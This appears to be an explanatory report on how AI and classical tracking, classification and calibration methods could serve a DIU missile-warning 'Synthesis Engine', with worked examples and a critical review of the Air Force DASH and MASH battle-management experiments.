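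Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) instead calculates how probable each arrangement is and updates every track with an average of the reports, weighted by those probabilities. If the differences between predictions and reports have a standard deviation of 3 kilometres, and there are no missed or false reports, the arrangement with a total error of 25 is about nine times as probable as the one with 65. Their probabilities are therefore roughly 90% and 10%. JPDA updates the first track with an average report of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8, or about 3.5 kilometres, and the second with one of about 7.5 kilometres.

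The real reports were 5 kilometres apart, but these averages are only 4 kilometres apart. If the objects fly side by side for a while, the averaging can pull their tracks together until the software can no longer distinguish them. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues call this coalescence in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023). They found that MHT tends to push tracks too far apart instead.

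If two objects are at practically the same spot and each report has a random error of 1 kilometre, the two reports will be about 1.1 kilometres apart on average. If the software always assigns the western report to the western track, it will keep showing a gap that does not exist.

The number of ways to match reports to tracks is a bigger obstacle. Each track may match any report or none, and each report may be a false alarm. *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) counts 34 possible arrangements for three objects and three reports. The same method gives 1,546 for five of each and about 235 million for ten. MHT also has to follow these arrangements across scans, and with 34 choices per scan, there are about 45 million possible histories after five scans.

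Gating helps a lot when objects are far apart. In that three-object case, it leaves only 5 of the 34 arrangements, which would mean 3,125 histories after five scans. It saves the least work on tight groups, which require the most computation, because their objects fall inside one another's gates. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021) puts the practical limit for adding up every joint arrangement at about seven objects.

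Tracking software therefore uses approximations. MHT software deletes improbable hypotheses and merges similar ones, at the risk of deleting the correct one. Kropfreiter and colleagues recommend belief propagation, which approximates the JPDA average by passing probabilities between tracks and reports, without listing every arrangement. In four simulated scenarios, belief propagation did not push tracks apart, and it merged them much less than JPDA did.

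Draves and colleagues, including two engineers from Lockheed Martin Space, also reduced the number of combinations, but by having each sensor first group its own measurements into tracks. The central software then works out which tracks belong to the same object. The Synthesis Engine would have to do something similar if other systems send it finished tracks, as its low data rate suggests, although the sensors in Draves's simulation also pass on their measurements.

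A simulation compared the new method with an older tracker that used global nearest neighbour association. It modelled a network of 108 satellites, ten of which observed a cluster of airborne objects that slowly moved apart. The new method soon assigned nearly every report to the right track, while the older tracker performed poorly at first and tended to create duplicate tracks. Results were similar whether one computer or two combined the data.

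The method achieved this partly by discarding sensor tracks with confused histories, and it used fewer than 80% of the tracks. One object lost its second viewing angle as a result, and its track drifted. The scoring also gave the method a slight advantage, because it used the method's final choice of hypotheses but the older tracker's choices at each step. A warning crew couldn't wait for that final choice, because it would need an answer before the end of the scenario.

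### Objects too close to separate

All of these methods assume that each report comes from at most one object. This assumption fails when a sensor reports two objects as one. Light spreads as it passes through a telescope, so even a perfect telescope turns a distant point into a small blob. Two points are hard to separate if the angle between them is less than about 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the telescope.

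A telescope half a metre wide that observes infrared light at 4 micrometres can separate objects only if they are at least about 10 millionths of a radian apart. That is 350 metres at a distance of 36,000 kilometres and 10 metres at 1,000 kilometres. Radars can often separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by tens of metres, but a beam one degree wide covers 35 kilometres from side to side at a range of 2,000 kilometres. Combining the two kinds of sensor can therefore separate objects that neither could separate alone.

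Several research groups have tried to separate merged objects in a single image. *DISTA-Net* (2025) describes its neural network as the first deep-learning attempt to do this in infrared images. Its successor, *DISTA-Net++* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has produced much better results. The newer network estimates how many objects a blob contains, divides the pixels into smaller cells, keeps one bright point per estimated object, and then adjusts each point's position within its cell.

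The new network was trained and tested on simulated images containing one to five objects. It counted the objects correctly in 97% of the test images, compared with 49% for the earlier network, which had the best result among the 22 methods used for comparison, and 12% for a classical algorithm called ISTA. The new network's typical position error was about a third of the earlier network's.

These results may overstate the network's ability, because the simulated objects were almost equally bright. Each had a brightness of 220 to 250 units, so four objects totaled at most 1,000 units and five totaled at least 1,100. If all the light fell inside the image, a program could have counted the objects by adding up the pixel values. A warhead, a spent rocket stage and small debris would differ far more in brightness, so a blob's total brightness would be a much less reliable guide to how many objects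 it contained.

The main test images also contained no noise. When Xu and colleagues added noise, their network still did much better than its predecessor, but the other methods did so badly that beating them does not show how accurate the network was. Accuracy also fell with larger groups of objects. After training with up to ten objects, the network counted groups of nine correctly about 60% of the time.

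They used simulations because nobody can label a real image with the number of objects in a blob if the image does not show that number. A flight test with objects at known positions could supply the labels, but it would be expensive and produce few examples.

Speed is a smaller problem. Many of these networks repeat a set of calculations several times to refine their answer. *Beyond Unfolding* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repetition with a single pass and reported similar accuracy at 60 times the speed.

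DIU asks for high-confidence notifications even for "co-located" objects in degraded data. If two objects are in the same place and the sensors are working badly, the software will sometimes be unable to tell how many there are. More observations may help if the objects later move apart or another sensor sees them from a different angle. Decoys make the job harder because an adversary designs them to resemble the real weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported that DIU had separately asked companies for sensors that could distinguish decoys from real weapons.

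Tracks can also swap identities when objects pass close to each other. Every position may still be correct afterwards, but each object now has the other's history. If analysts had judged one satellite harmless after watching it for months, that judgement would now be attached to the other satellite. A test that measured only position errors would not detect the swap.

Small alignment errors can also make the software show one object as two. Suppose two sensors each have a random error with a standard deviation of 200 metres, but one is misaligned so that all its reports are 1 kilometre too far east. Random error alone gives the difference between their reports of the same object a standard deviation of about 280 metres. A gap of 1 kilometre is about 3.5 standard deviations, so the gate rejects the match.

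More precise sensors make this problem worse. With random errors of 2 kilometres, the gate would be wide enough to accept reports with the same misalignment. Collecting more reports does not help, because averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones. Engineers can widen the gate, but the software will then combine reports of separate objects. They can better solve the problem by observing an object whose position is already known, such as a friendly satellite, and correcting the sensor's alignment.

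### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning can help before tracking starts by finding signals too faint for a simple threshold. A sensor normally reports only signals above a certain strength, and lowering that threshold lets in more noise. Software can instead add together many images along a path the object might have taken. Adding 16 images makes a steady signal 16 times as strong but random noise only about four times as strong, so the signal stands out about four times as clearly.

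A neural network can also learn what the background looks like. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), which had Australian defence funding, used one to pick out targets among radar echoes from the sea and then a classical tracker to follow them. The combination did better than the existing methods in every scenario tested, but the paper left closely spaced targets for later work. The Synthesis Engine could use techniques like this only if it received raw sensor data.

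Other researchers have also trained networks to do the association. Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, compared their network, CNSF, with several trackers in two-dimensional simulations, using 50 test runs at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the sensor missed 15% of the objects in each frame and produced about 15 false reports. The table gives the average error for four of the trackers. This error combines position errors with a penalty of one unit for each missed or false object.

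| Tracker | Type | Easy | Medium | Hard | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHT | Classical | 0.58 | 1.60 | 2.58 | 89 |
| PMBM | Classical | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 | Neural network | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 117 |
| CNSF | Neural network with Kalman-style updates | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 31 |

PMBM is a newer classical method that also estimates the probability that each object exists. It beat the older neural network, Track-MT3, by a wide margin in the easy runs but lost to it in the hard ones, and was slightly better on average. CNSF was the fastest and had the lowest error at every difficulty level, with an average error about 17% below PMBM's.

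The comparison was somewhat uneven. Liu and Dai gave the classical trackers the true values for noise, detection rates and false reports, which no operator would have, but limited them to a few hypotheses, only eight for MHT. CNSF trained on simulations with the same three levels of difficulty as the test, so the results do not show how well it would track a weapon that moved in an unfamiliar way.

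CNSF also draws heavily on the older methods. It predicts and updates each track much as a Kalman filter does, with learned corrections to both steps. It also discourages assigning the same report to two tracks. When Liu and Dai removed that restriction, the average error rose from 0.88 to 1.52, and the error from false objects grew to over five times its previous size in the hard runs. The network keeps only one estimate per track, which Liu and Dai name as its main limitation when it stays unclear for a long time which report belongs to which track. Missiles or satellites flying in a tight group would create that situation.

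Classical methods have the clearest advantage when the physics is well known. A Kalman filter can use the equations of gravity to predict the coasting path of a new type of missile without training on examples of it. Its decisions are also easier to explain. The software can show an operator that it rejected a match because the report was four standard deviations from the prediction. DIU requires transparent reasoning, and a neural network's choices can't be explained this simply.

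Both approaches are used to spot satellite manoeuvres. The usual method compares a satellite's predicted position with its measured one and raises an alert when the gap exceeds a set limit. *AstroMind* (2026) calls the Kalman filter the workhorse for this and notes that false alarms remain a problem, because a small manoeuvre can look like measurement noise. Even with a strict limit of three standard deviations, about 0.27% of checks will exceed it by chance if the errors follow a normal distribution. Checking 30,000 objects once a day would then produce about 80 false alarms.

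A neural network can look for patterns across a whole series of measurements instead of a single gap. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) says such networks are often very accurate, but many accept only a fixed number of measurements, which is a problem when sensors observe a satellite at irregular intervals. The paper proposes a mathematical test instead, which was faster and more accurate than competing methods in several scenarios between the Earth and the Moon.

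Another classical option is to run several filters at once, for example one that assumes the satellite is coasting and another that assumes it is firing a thruster. The software gives more weight to whichever filter better fits the latest reports. This approach suits maneuvering satellites because their motion before and after a burn follows well-known laws, and only the timing and strength of the burn are uncertain. Researchers are still refining it, as in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026).

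## How could it say what an object is, and how far can its confidence be trusted?

A track shows where an object is going but not what it is. To classify the object, software compares its brightness, radar echo, acceleration and path with threat models and looks for the best match.

US warning systems already identify missiles by type. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, the satellites can identify a missile's type and its speed at burnout. Microwaves & RF's *SBIRS GEO Satellites Track Missiles Using Infrared Data* describes launch reports that give the missile's type, launch point, launch time, direction and predicted impact, which operators review before release. An AI tool would therefore have to improve on an existing function. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian’s Edge* mentions software that could instantly identify the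 missile a warning crew is tracking, but only as an example of a possible use.

### Matching a missile to a threat model

A rocket's acceleration helps identify it. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so a steady thrust accelerates it more and more strongly. Suppose that, after allowing for gravity and air resistance, the thrust accelerates a missile at 20 metres per second squared, and at 25 metres per second squared 25 seconds later. The missile must have lost a fifth of its mass. If the engine burns fuel at a steady rate, the speed of its exhaust is

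v = Δt / (1/a₁ − 1/a₂) = 25 / (1/20 − 1/25) = 2,500 metres per second

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accelerations and Δt is the time between them. Different engines and fuels have different exhaust speeds, and the result does not depend on how steeply the missile climbs.

The patent *Maximum-Likelihood Rocket Identifier* (Boka, 2008) uses this kind of physics. Older software compared a missile's height and speed with a template of the whole flight. Boka explains that this tended to fail when the launch time was uncertain or the missile flew a higher or lower path than usual. The patented method estimates properties of the rocket, such as its thrust, fuel consumption and burn time, and calculates how well they fit each stored rocket type.

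In a simplified example with invented numbers, type A burns for 64 seconds and type B for 79. A sensor measures a burn of 70 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, so the measurement is 2 standard deviations from A and 3 from B. If the errors follow a normal distribution, type A is about 12 times as likely as type B to produce this measurement (e^((3² − 2²)/2) ≈ 12). If the two types are equally common, the probability of type A is about 92%.

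That figure holds only if the missile is one of the two types. A real type A would give a measurement this far off only about 5% of the time, so neither match is good. If the missile is a new type C with a 70-second burn, the software will still report type A with 92% confidence unless it can reject both known types.

*Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* notes that radar can also estimate a missile's length while its engines are burning, though with only 10 to 20 measurements. After burnout, the task is to separate the warhead from debris and decoys. A spinning or wobbling object slightly changes the frequency of the radar echo, in a pattern that depends on its shape and motion. For satellites, telescopes can record a light curve, which shows how brightness changes over time. A tumbling rocket stage usually flickers in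 a regular pattern, while the brightness of a satellite that holds its orientation changes more smoothly.

Machine learning can compare whole flights without a detailed model of the engine. Dichter's 2021 *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* describes a program that compares a rocket's height and speed with recorded launches. It stretches or compresses time to get the best fit, so it can still match a flight in which a burn starts late. It then classifies the launch using the three closest matches, giving extra weight to rarer types.

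Dichter took the data from webcasts of 122 launches by three manufacturers and treated each manufacturer's rockets as one type. In 100,000 trials with up to 30 seconds of data, the program misidentified the type about 12% of the time. Always guessing the most common type would have been wrong for 18% of the launches, and for a larger share of the trials, because they included rarer types more often. The program did better with longer observations and worse on launches with few close matches in the collection. A warning crew would have a harder task, with noisier data and many more types to choose from.

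### Who builds the threat models

Several US intelligence centres, led by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), share the work on foreign missiles. The first four rows of the table follow GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), and the last follows the U.S. Space Force's *Threat Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis Guidance* (2025).

| Centre | Parent organisation | Weapons it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and Space Intelligence Center | DIA | Ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 1,000 km, and some shorter ones |
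| National Air and Space Intelligence Center | Air Force | Ballistic missiles with ranges above 1,000 km |
| Office of Naval Intelligence | Navy | Ballistic missiles launched from submarines and ships |
| National Ground Intelligence Center | Army | Missile launchers and transporters, and some missiles with ranges below 300 km |
| National Space Intelligence Center | Space Force | Foreign satellites and weapons against satellites |

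The centres describe each missile's size, performance and appearance to sensors. Intelligence officials told GAO that an assessment usually takes months and sometimes a year or longer. Demand was also growing, because ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops US missile defences, was still using assessments written between 2014 and 2016 for some design decisions. It asked for new country assessments every year instead of every two years, but two of the centres called this unrealistic with the staff they had.

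The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) has since listed large language models among the major changes at its missile centre, so AI may already be speeding up some of this work. But someone also has to turn the written assessment into a computer model and check the result against what is known about the weapon.

MDA built its own models because the intelligence centres' models lacked the detail it needed. GAO found that DIA had not validated any of the models MDA had developed since 2004. In one ground test, independent evaluators could certify only some of the threat models. Intelligence officials worried that MDA's engineering judgements could make a defence system perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the real threat. In May 2022 the two sides set up a permanent programme to develop models jointly, and GAO now lists all three of its recommendations as implemented.

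Validation is still too slow to be called real-time. *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a team that checks how far a model may differ from the real weapon and helps obtain foreign equipment for testing. In fiscal year 2025, the team finished 20 radio-frequency, infrared and optical models and more than 50 detailed models for electronic warfare.

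### What real-time updating could mean

DIU's request for continuously updated performance models could mean only that the software should revise its estimate for the missile in flight. If the engine burned for longer than the stored value, the software would predict a longer range for that missile and leave the library unchanged. A more ambitious version would add every flight to the library, which would affect how the software identified the next launch. DIU might also want the classifier to be retrained automatically, since it favours bidders who can do that.

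Microwaves & RF reports that analysts can replay recorded SBIRS data later to study a missile's performance and update the database. This gives them time to notice that a launch did not fit the type first reported.

Updating immediately makes it easier for an error to reinforce itself. In the earlier example, suppose the 64-second burn time for type A is the average of four flights. Four launches of the unknown type C follow, each with a measured burn of 70 seconds. The software identifies all four as type A and adds them to the average, which rises to 67 seconds. The next type C launch is then only 1 standard deviation from the type A average, and the software's confidence in the wrong answer has risen from 92% to 98%.

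Provenance records make this damage reversible. If the library lists the flights behind each average, analysts who later discover type C can remove its four flights and restore the value of 64 seconds. Without those records, they would have only the average of 67 seconds and couldn't tell which launches had produced it.

Held-out tests can catch some errors earlier. Engineers set aside launches whose identity they know from other evidence, such as recovered debris, and never use them for training or updating. They test each new version of the model on these launches before accepting it. A genuine type A with a 64-second burn would still match the corrupted model for type A much better than the one for type B, so counting correct names would not reveal the error. The engineers would also have to check whether the fit had become worse. If the set contained no type C launches, the test could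 not show how the software would treat one.

The Space Force's 2025 guidance on modelling, simulation and analysis points towards a more cautious approach. It bars models of foreign space weapons that the defence intelligence centres have neither produced nor validated. Analysts may depart from the official intelligence in some studies, but they must label these as "excursions" and explain the differences. It is unclear whether the guidance would apply to a model inside live warning software, but a supplier could follow the same principle by keeping the validated model unchanged and storing the software's revisions as a separate, provisional copy.

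### Who launched it?

Attribution means identifying who launched a weapon as well as the weapon itself. A launch point on land usually indicates the country, but one at sea may not. Identifying the responsible unit requires other information, such as which brigade uses the site and what it has done before.

A knowledge graph can link such facts. A small invented one might contain these:

- Site Alder hosts the 7th Missile Brigade (satellite image, 2025).
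- The 7th Missile Brigade operates type B missiles (intelligence report, 2023).
- Ten of the last eleven launches from Site Alder were type B, and one was type A (warning records).

Suppose the missile with the 70-second burn came from Site Alder. The software can follow the links from the site to the brigade and then to its weapons. The burn time alone made type A about 12 times as likely as type B, but type B has been ten times as common at this site. Including the site's history reduces the probability of type A from 92% to about 55%, so the software should report that it cannot tell the two apart.

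The graph would mislead the software if the brigade had replaced its type B missiles with type A in the spring. The dates and sources on each link would help an analyst spot the problem by showing that the report about the brigade's weapons is from 2023. Attribution can also reinforce its own errors. If the software wrongly recorded this launch as type B, the count would become eleven out of twelve, which would make type B look more likely next time.

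A missile's type and unit don't reveal the purpose of its launch. The same missile could be on a test flight or carrying a real warhead, and some types can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

Attribution in orbit is often harder. A satellite may stop working because of a fault, a piece of debris, a solar storm, jamming or an attack. A foreign satellite that passed nearby an hour earlier would be suspicious, but that would not establish the cause. A year before DIU's request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) still listed the attribution of actions in space from visible, infrared, radio and laser measurements as a research topic for the Space Force.

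### Measuring calibration

Engineers measure calibration by grouping past alerts with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share that were right.

Suppose the software has issued 100 alerts. It gave 60 of them a score of 90%, and 48 of those were right, which is 80%. It gave the other 40 a score of 60%, and 24 of those were right, which is exactly 60%. The gap is 10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting the gaps by the number of alerts gives

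(60 × 10 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 6 percentage points

This average is called the expected calibration error. Calculating it requires someone to establish the truth about each alert, which can take a long time when a satellite has manoeuvred for unknown reasons.

Software can be well calibrated and still be useless. If 10 of every 10,000 events are real threats, software that gives every event a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help a crew find the ten.

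### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Take 10,000 events, of which 10 are real threats. The sensor detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless events. (These numbers are invented and do not describe any real system.)

On average, the sensor correctly raises 9.9 alerts and raises another 99.9 for harmless events. The probability that an alert is right is therefore

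9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

About ten in eleven alerts from the "99% accurate" sensor are false, because harmless events outnumber threats 999 to 1. An operator who hears only the accuracy figure might reasonably expect nearly every alert to be real.

A second sensor of the same quality would reduce false alarms if both had to flag an object before an alert was issued. If their errors are independent, the second sensor would confirm 9.8 of the real threats but only about one of the 99.9 false alarms. An alert would then be right about 91% of the time, but the system would miss about 2% of real threats instead of 1%.

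Alerts are much less reliable if the sensors share errors. Suppose half of the first sensor's false alarms recur in the second. About 50 false alarms then pass both checks, along with the same 9.8 real threats, so an alert is right only about 16% of the time. Even if one in ten false alarms recurs, an alert is right only about 50% of the time.

| Evidence required for an alert | Real threats | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
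|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Two sensors, one in ten false alarms shared | 9.8 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms shared | 9.8 | 50.0 | 16% |

Sensors can share errors for many reasons. Two infrared satellites may detect the same bright reflection from a cloud. A radar and a satellite have less in common physically, but their reports may pass through the same fusion software or be compared with the same faulty threat model. A bug in that software could make one mistake look like two confirmations. Running a second AI model has the same weakness if both models learned from the same data.

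Suppliers can measure this by counting how often false alarms coincide. With the rates in the example, two independent sensors should both raise a false alarm on about one harmless event in 10,000. If a test finds 50 in 10,000, the software should not treat the second sensor as full confirmation. This matters for the Synthesis Engine because it is meant to bring many sources into one system.

The reliability of an alert also depends on how common threats are. If a crisis raised the number of real threats from 10 to 100 in 10,000 events, an alert from the single sensor would be right 50% of the time instead of 9%, even though the sensor had not changed. A confidence score therefore includes an assumption about how common threats are, and operators need to know that assumption. Otherwise they might raise their estimate because of an intelligence report that the score already reflects.

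### New weapons and rare events

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong for the weapons that matter most. For example, software might give 1,000 alerts a confidence score of 90%. Of these, 900 involve familiar missiles, and the software identifies 873 of them correctly, or 97%. The other 100 involve new weapons, and it identifies only 27 correctly. Overall, it is right 900 times out of 1,000, so its calibration looks perfect.

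There are too few examples of new weapons to solve this by measuring the software's accuracy on them separately. If it correctly identified ten out of ten launches of a new missile, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing by the same standard that it was right at least 99% of the time would take about 300 correct answers in a row, and no country is likely to provide that many launches of a new weapon.

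*Supervised Classification of LEO Debris Families Using Multi-Set Proper Elements* (2025) uses neural networks to classify debris in low orbit. It cautions that networks trained on the known population may perform poorly when unidentified objects differ from it. To work in general, a model would also have to predict how that population will change. A threat library has the same problem, made harder because an adversary may deliberately change its weapons.

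Some researchers train software to recognise when an object belongs to none of the known classes. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) creates artificial training examples outside the known classes and gives them "soft" labels, which spread the probability over several classes. The software then scores how identifiable each object is. On two widely used datasets, this method worked better than those it was compared with. In the missile example, the crew might have seen from such a score that type C was a poor match for everything in the library.

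Khoshbakht and Aptoula (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Generalization through Spectral-Spatial Uncertainty Disentanglement for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, address unknown classes and changed conditions together. Their images record many wavelengths of light, and their method separates uncertainty about the spectrum from uncertainty about the spatial pattern. A similar separation could help a missile warning crew recognize, for example, that a missile's path was ordinary but its exhaust was unlike any in the library. These methods still have to be tested on missile data, using weapons absent from the training data.

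Detecting that something has changed may be easier than naming it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has developed a model called MuyGPs that predicts a satellite's brightness and gives a range within which the next observations should fall. Its developers tested the predictions on a public catalogue of 43 satellites. They suggest that a person should look when more than a few observations in a row fall outside the range. This requires a record of how that satellite normally behaves, but not an example of every possible threat. An alert would mean only that the observations are unusual, which is less informative than a weapon's name but also less likely to be wrong.

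If alerts that the software scores at 90% are right only 80% of the time, engineers can also recalibrate it by lowering those scores to match. This requires recent examples with known answers, so it works best for common objects and helps little in the first hours of a war against an unfamiliar weapon.

### What simulated data can fix

Synthetic (simulated) data can supply examples that are rare or missing in the real records. A simulator can fly one missile along thousands of paths, vary its engine performance and add sensor noise, and the correct answer is always known. Dichter planned to use simulated flights to fill the gaps between the 122 recorded launches. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's research topics include simulated tracking data for training software to detect satellite manoeuvres.

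Simulation can also introduce a false base rate. Engineers might train a classifier on equal numbers of threats and harmless events so that it has enough examples of threats. With the sensor in the earlier example, an alert would be right 99% of the time in that training set but only 9% of the time in operation. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know the true rate. In the example, harmless events are 999 times as common as threats, so the training odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 999, a probability of 9%. Before a war, however, nobody knows the true rate of attacks very well.

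A simulator contains only what its builders know or assume. Suppose they believe that a country's decoys tumble while its warheads spin steadily. Software trained on this simulation may learn to treat tumbling as proof that an object is a decoy, and it could score 99% on a simulated test. If the country later built a decoy that spun steadily, the software would label it a warhead with high confidence. More simulations would not reveal the mistake, because they would all contain the same assumption.

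A test is more useful if it uses a different simulator, built by people who did not share data or assumptions with the first team. Testing on real flights is better still, even if there are only a few. If the software is wrong 1% of the time in simulation but gets three of ten real launches wrong, the simulation is almost certainly missing something important.

### Do stated reasons help?

DIU requires transparent reasoning, but an explanation can be true and still misleading. Suppose an alert comes with a score of 85% and two reasons: the exhaust matched type A, and the missile came from a known type A site. Both may be true, but when engineers rerun the software without the exhaust data, the score falls only to 84%. The site determined almost the whole result, so the explanation gave the exhaust far too much prominence.

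Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to check is to remove a stated reason, as in this example, and see whether the answer changes. Engineers can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the name of the country, to see whether that affects the answer. These tests work best when the inputs provide different information. If the exhaust and the burn time carry much the same information, removing either one may change little even though the software uses both.

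An explanation is easier to check if it gives numbers, such as a measured burn time of 70 seconds against a stored value of 64, with a measurement error of 3 seconds. A language model's fluent paragraph about the missile's "characteristic burn profile" might sound just as convincing if the match were wrong.

The reasons given for an alert would help most if they included the evidence against it and the sources it depended on. For the launch from Site Alder, the operator should see that type B remained nearly as likely, that the report about the brigade was three years old, and that two apparent confirmations came from the same satellite. The last point could affect the alert's value as much as the difference between 91% and 16% in the base-rate example.

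DIU could test whether the explanations help by showing operators true and false alerts, with and without explanations. If the explanations work, operators should accept more true alerts and reject more false ones. If operators accept more of both, the explanations have increased their trust without improving their judgement. The test would also need realistic time limits, because an operator with only a few seconds to respond may read only the score.

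## How well has AI done this kind of work so far?

No public test has covered everything DIU wants from the Synthesis Engine. The closest evidence comes from Air Force planning experiments, Space Force warning and tracking software, and tools US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. The experiments have produced the best numbers, but their software was mostly used to decide how to respond to threats, whereas the Synthesis Engine would have to detect and identify them.

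### The DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three rounds of the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. In each round, programmers spent two weeks building AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with what people achieved unaided. Three official press articles describe the rounds, in order: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

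| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors about as common as people's |
| July | Choose a weapon for each target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy about the same as people's |
| September | Write a full plan of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

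In the April task, the tools took an object in the scenario and worked out what a crew could do about it, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The Air Force called this "perceive actionable entity", although the task was not identification, as the name might suggest. Four industry teams and one Air Force team wrote the software, and American and Canadian battle managers tested it. The battle managers worked through a simulated battle without help and then faced similar problems with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid answers.

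The crews used the tools only in the second phase, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The Air Force could have checked this by giving half of the crews the tools first. Also, if the software had the same error rate as people, it would have produced three times as many invalid answers along with three times as many valid ones.

### Fast plans that would not work

In July, six companies and a military team built tools to match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's plans were not viable.

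Claude called the errors subtle. In an example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A battle manager would have to know how the weapon works and check the forecast to notice the mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check, and expected a real product to take longer.

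The official article was more upbeat, citing one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is hypothetical, so 70% is the better guide to how the tool performed.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, a crew would have 90 invalid solutions mixed in with 210 valid ones. Checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, three times as long as people needed to write three plans. In practice, the software would rank its solutions and the crew would look at the first few. The Air Force would therefore learn more by measuring how often the top few were valid than by counting solutions.

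Reports of the speed gain differ widely. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold increase in plans per second, while the time to deliver a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. None of these figures measures how long it took a person to get a plan that was safe to use. The experiment could have measured this, since TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that teams with the software competed directly against teams without it.

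### How the best tool beat people in September

The third round was much more favourable to AI. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, investigating a strange radio signal and moving aircraft from a damaged base. 48% of their plans were judged "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the best AI tool's plans.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance. The software retained this material, while people forgot it under pressure.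 The data were also unclassified substitutes for what the participants normally use.

These conditions put people at a disadvantage, but a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and little time. A tool that can supply every weapon's range while a tired crew is struggling would be useful even if it did no better than experts in calm conditions.

The comparison is also less convincing because it sets the best tool against typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions for its algorithm. The Synthesis Engine would have to do this kind of preparation automatically within seconds, because it would receive live data from many sensors.

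The September result also doesn't show that developers had fixed July's problem with clouds. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The organisers saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented or irrelevant output, but choosing the wrong weapon for the weather is a different mistake.

The Air Force also did the scoring. There is no single correct plan, so the 97% and 48% depend on the judges' standards. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Knowing this could have influenced their scores in either direction. A missile warning test would be easier to score in this respect, because each identification would be either right or wrong.

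Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. They were also meant for only a small part of the job. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force divides battle management into 13 decisions, and each of the 2025 rounds tested one.

### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of these decisions in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified and categorised objects from incoming information, a second matched weapons or other resources to them, and a third wrote plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) presented the experiment as evidence that different companies' tools could work together. Of all the tasks in these experiments, the first tool's is the most similar to the Synthesis Engine's.

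DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager, Capt. Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. With the software, the team could do five or six in that time. This gain is far smaller than a factor of 400, but probably more realistic because it includes the people's own work. However, Sochia was comparing the team with its performance a week earlier, so practice may again account for some of the improvement.

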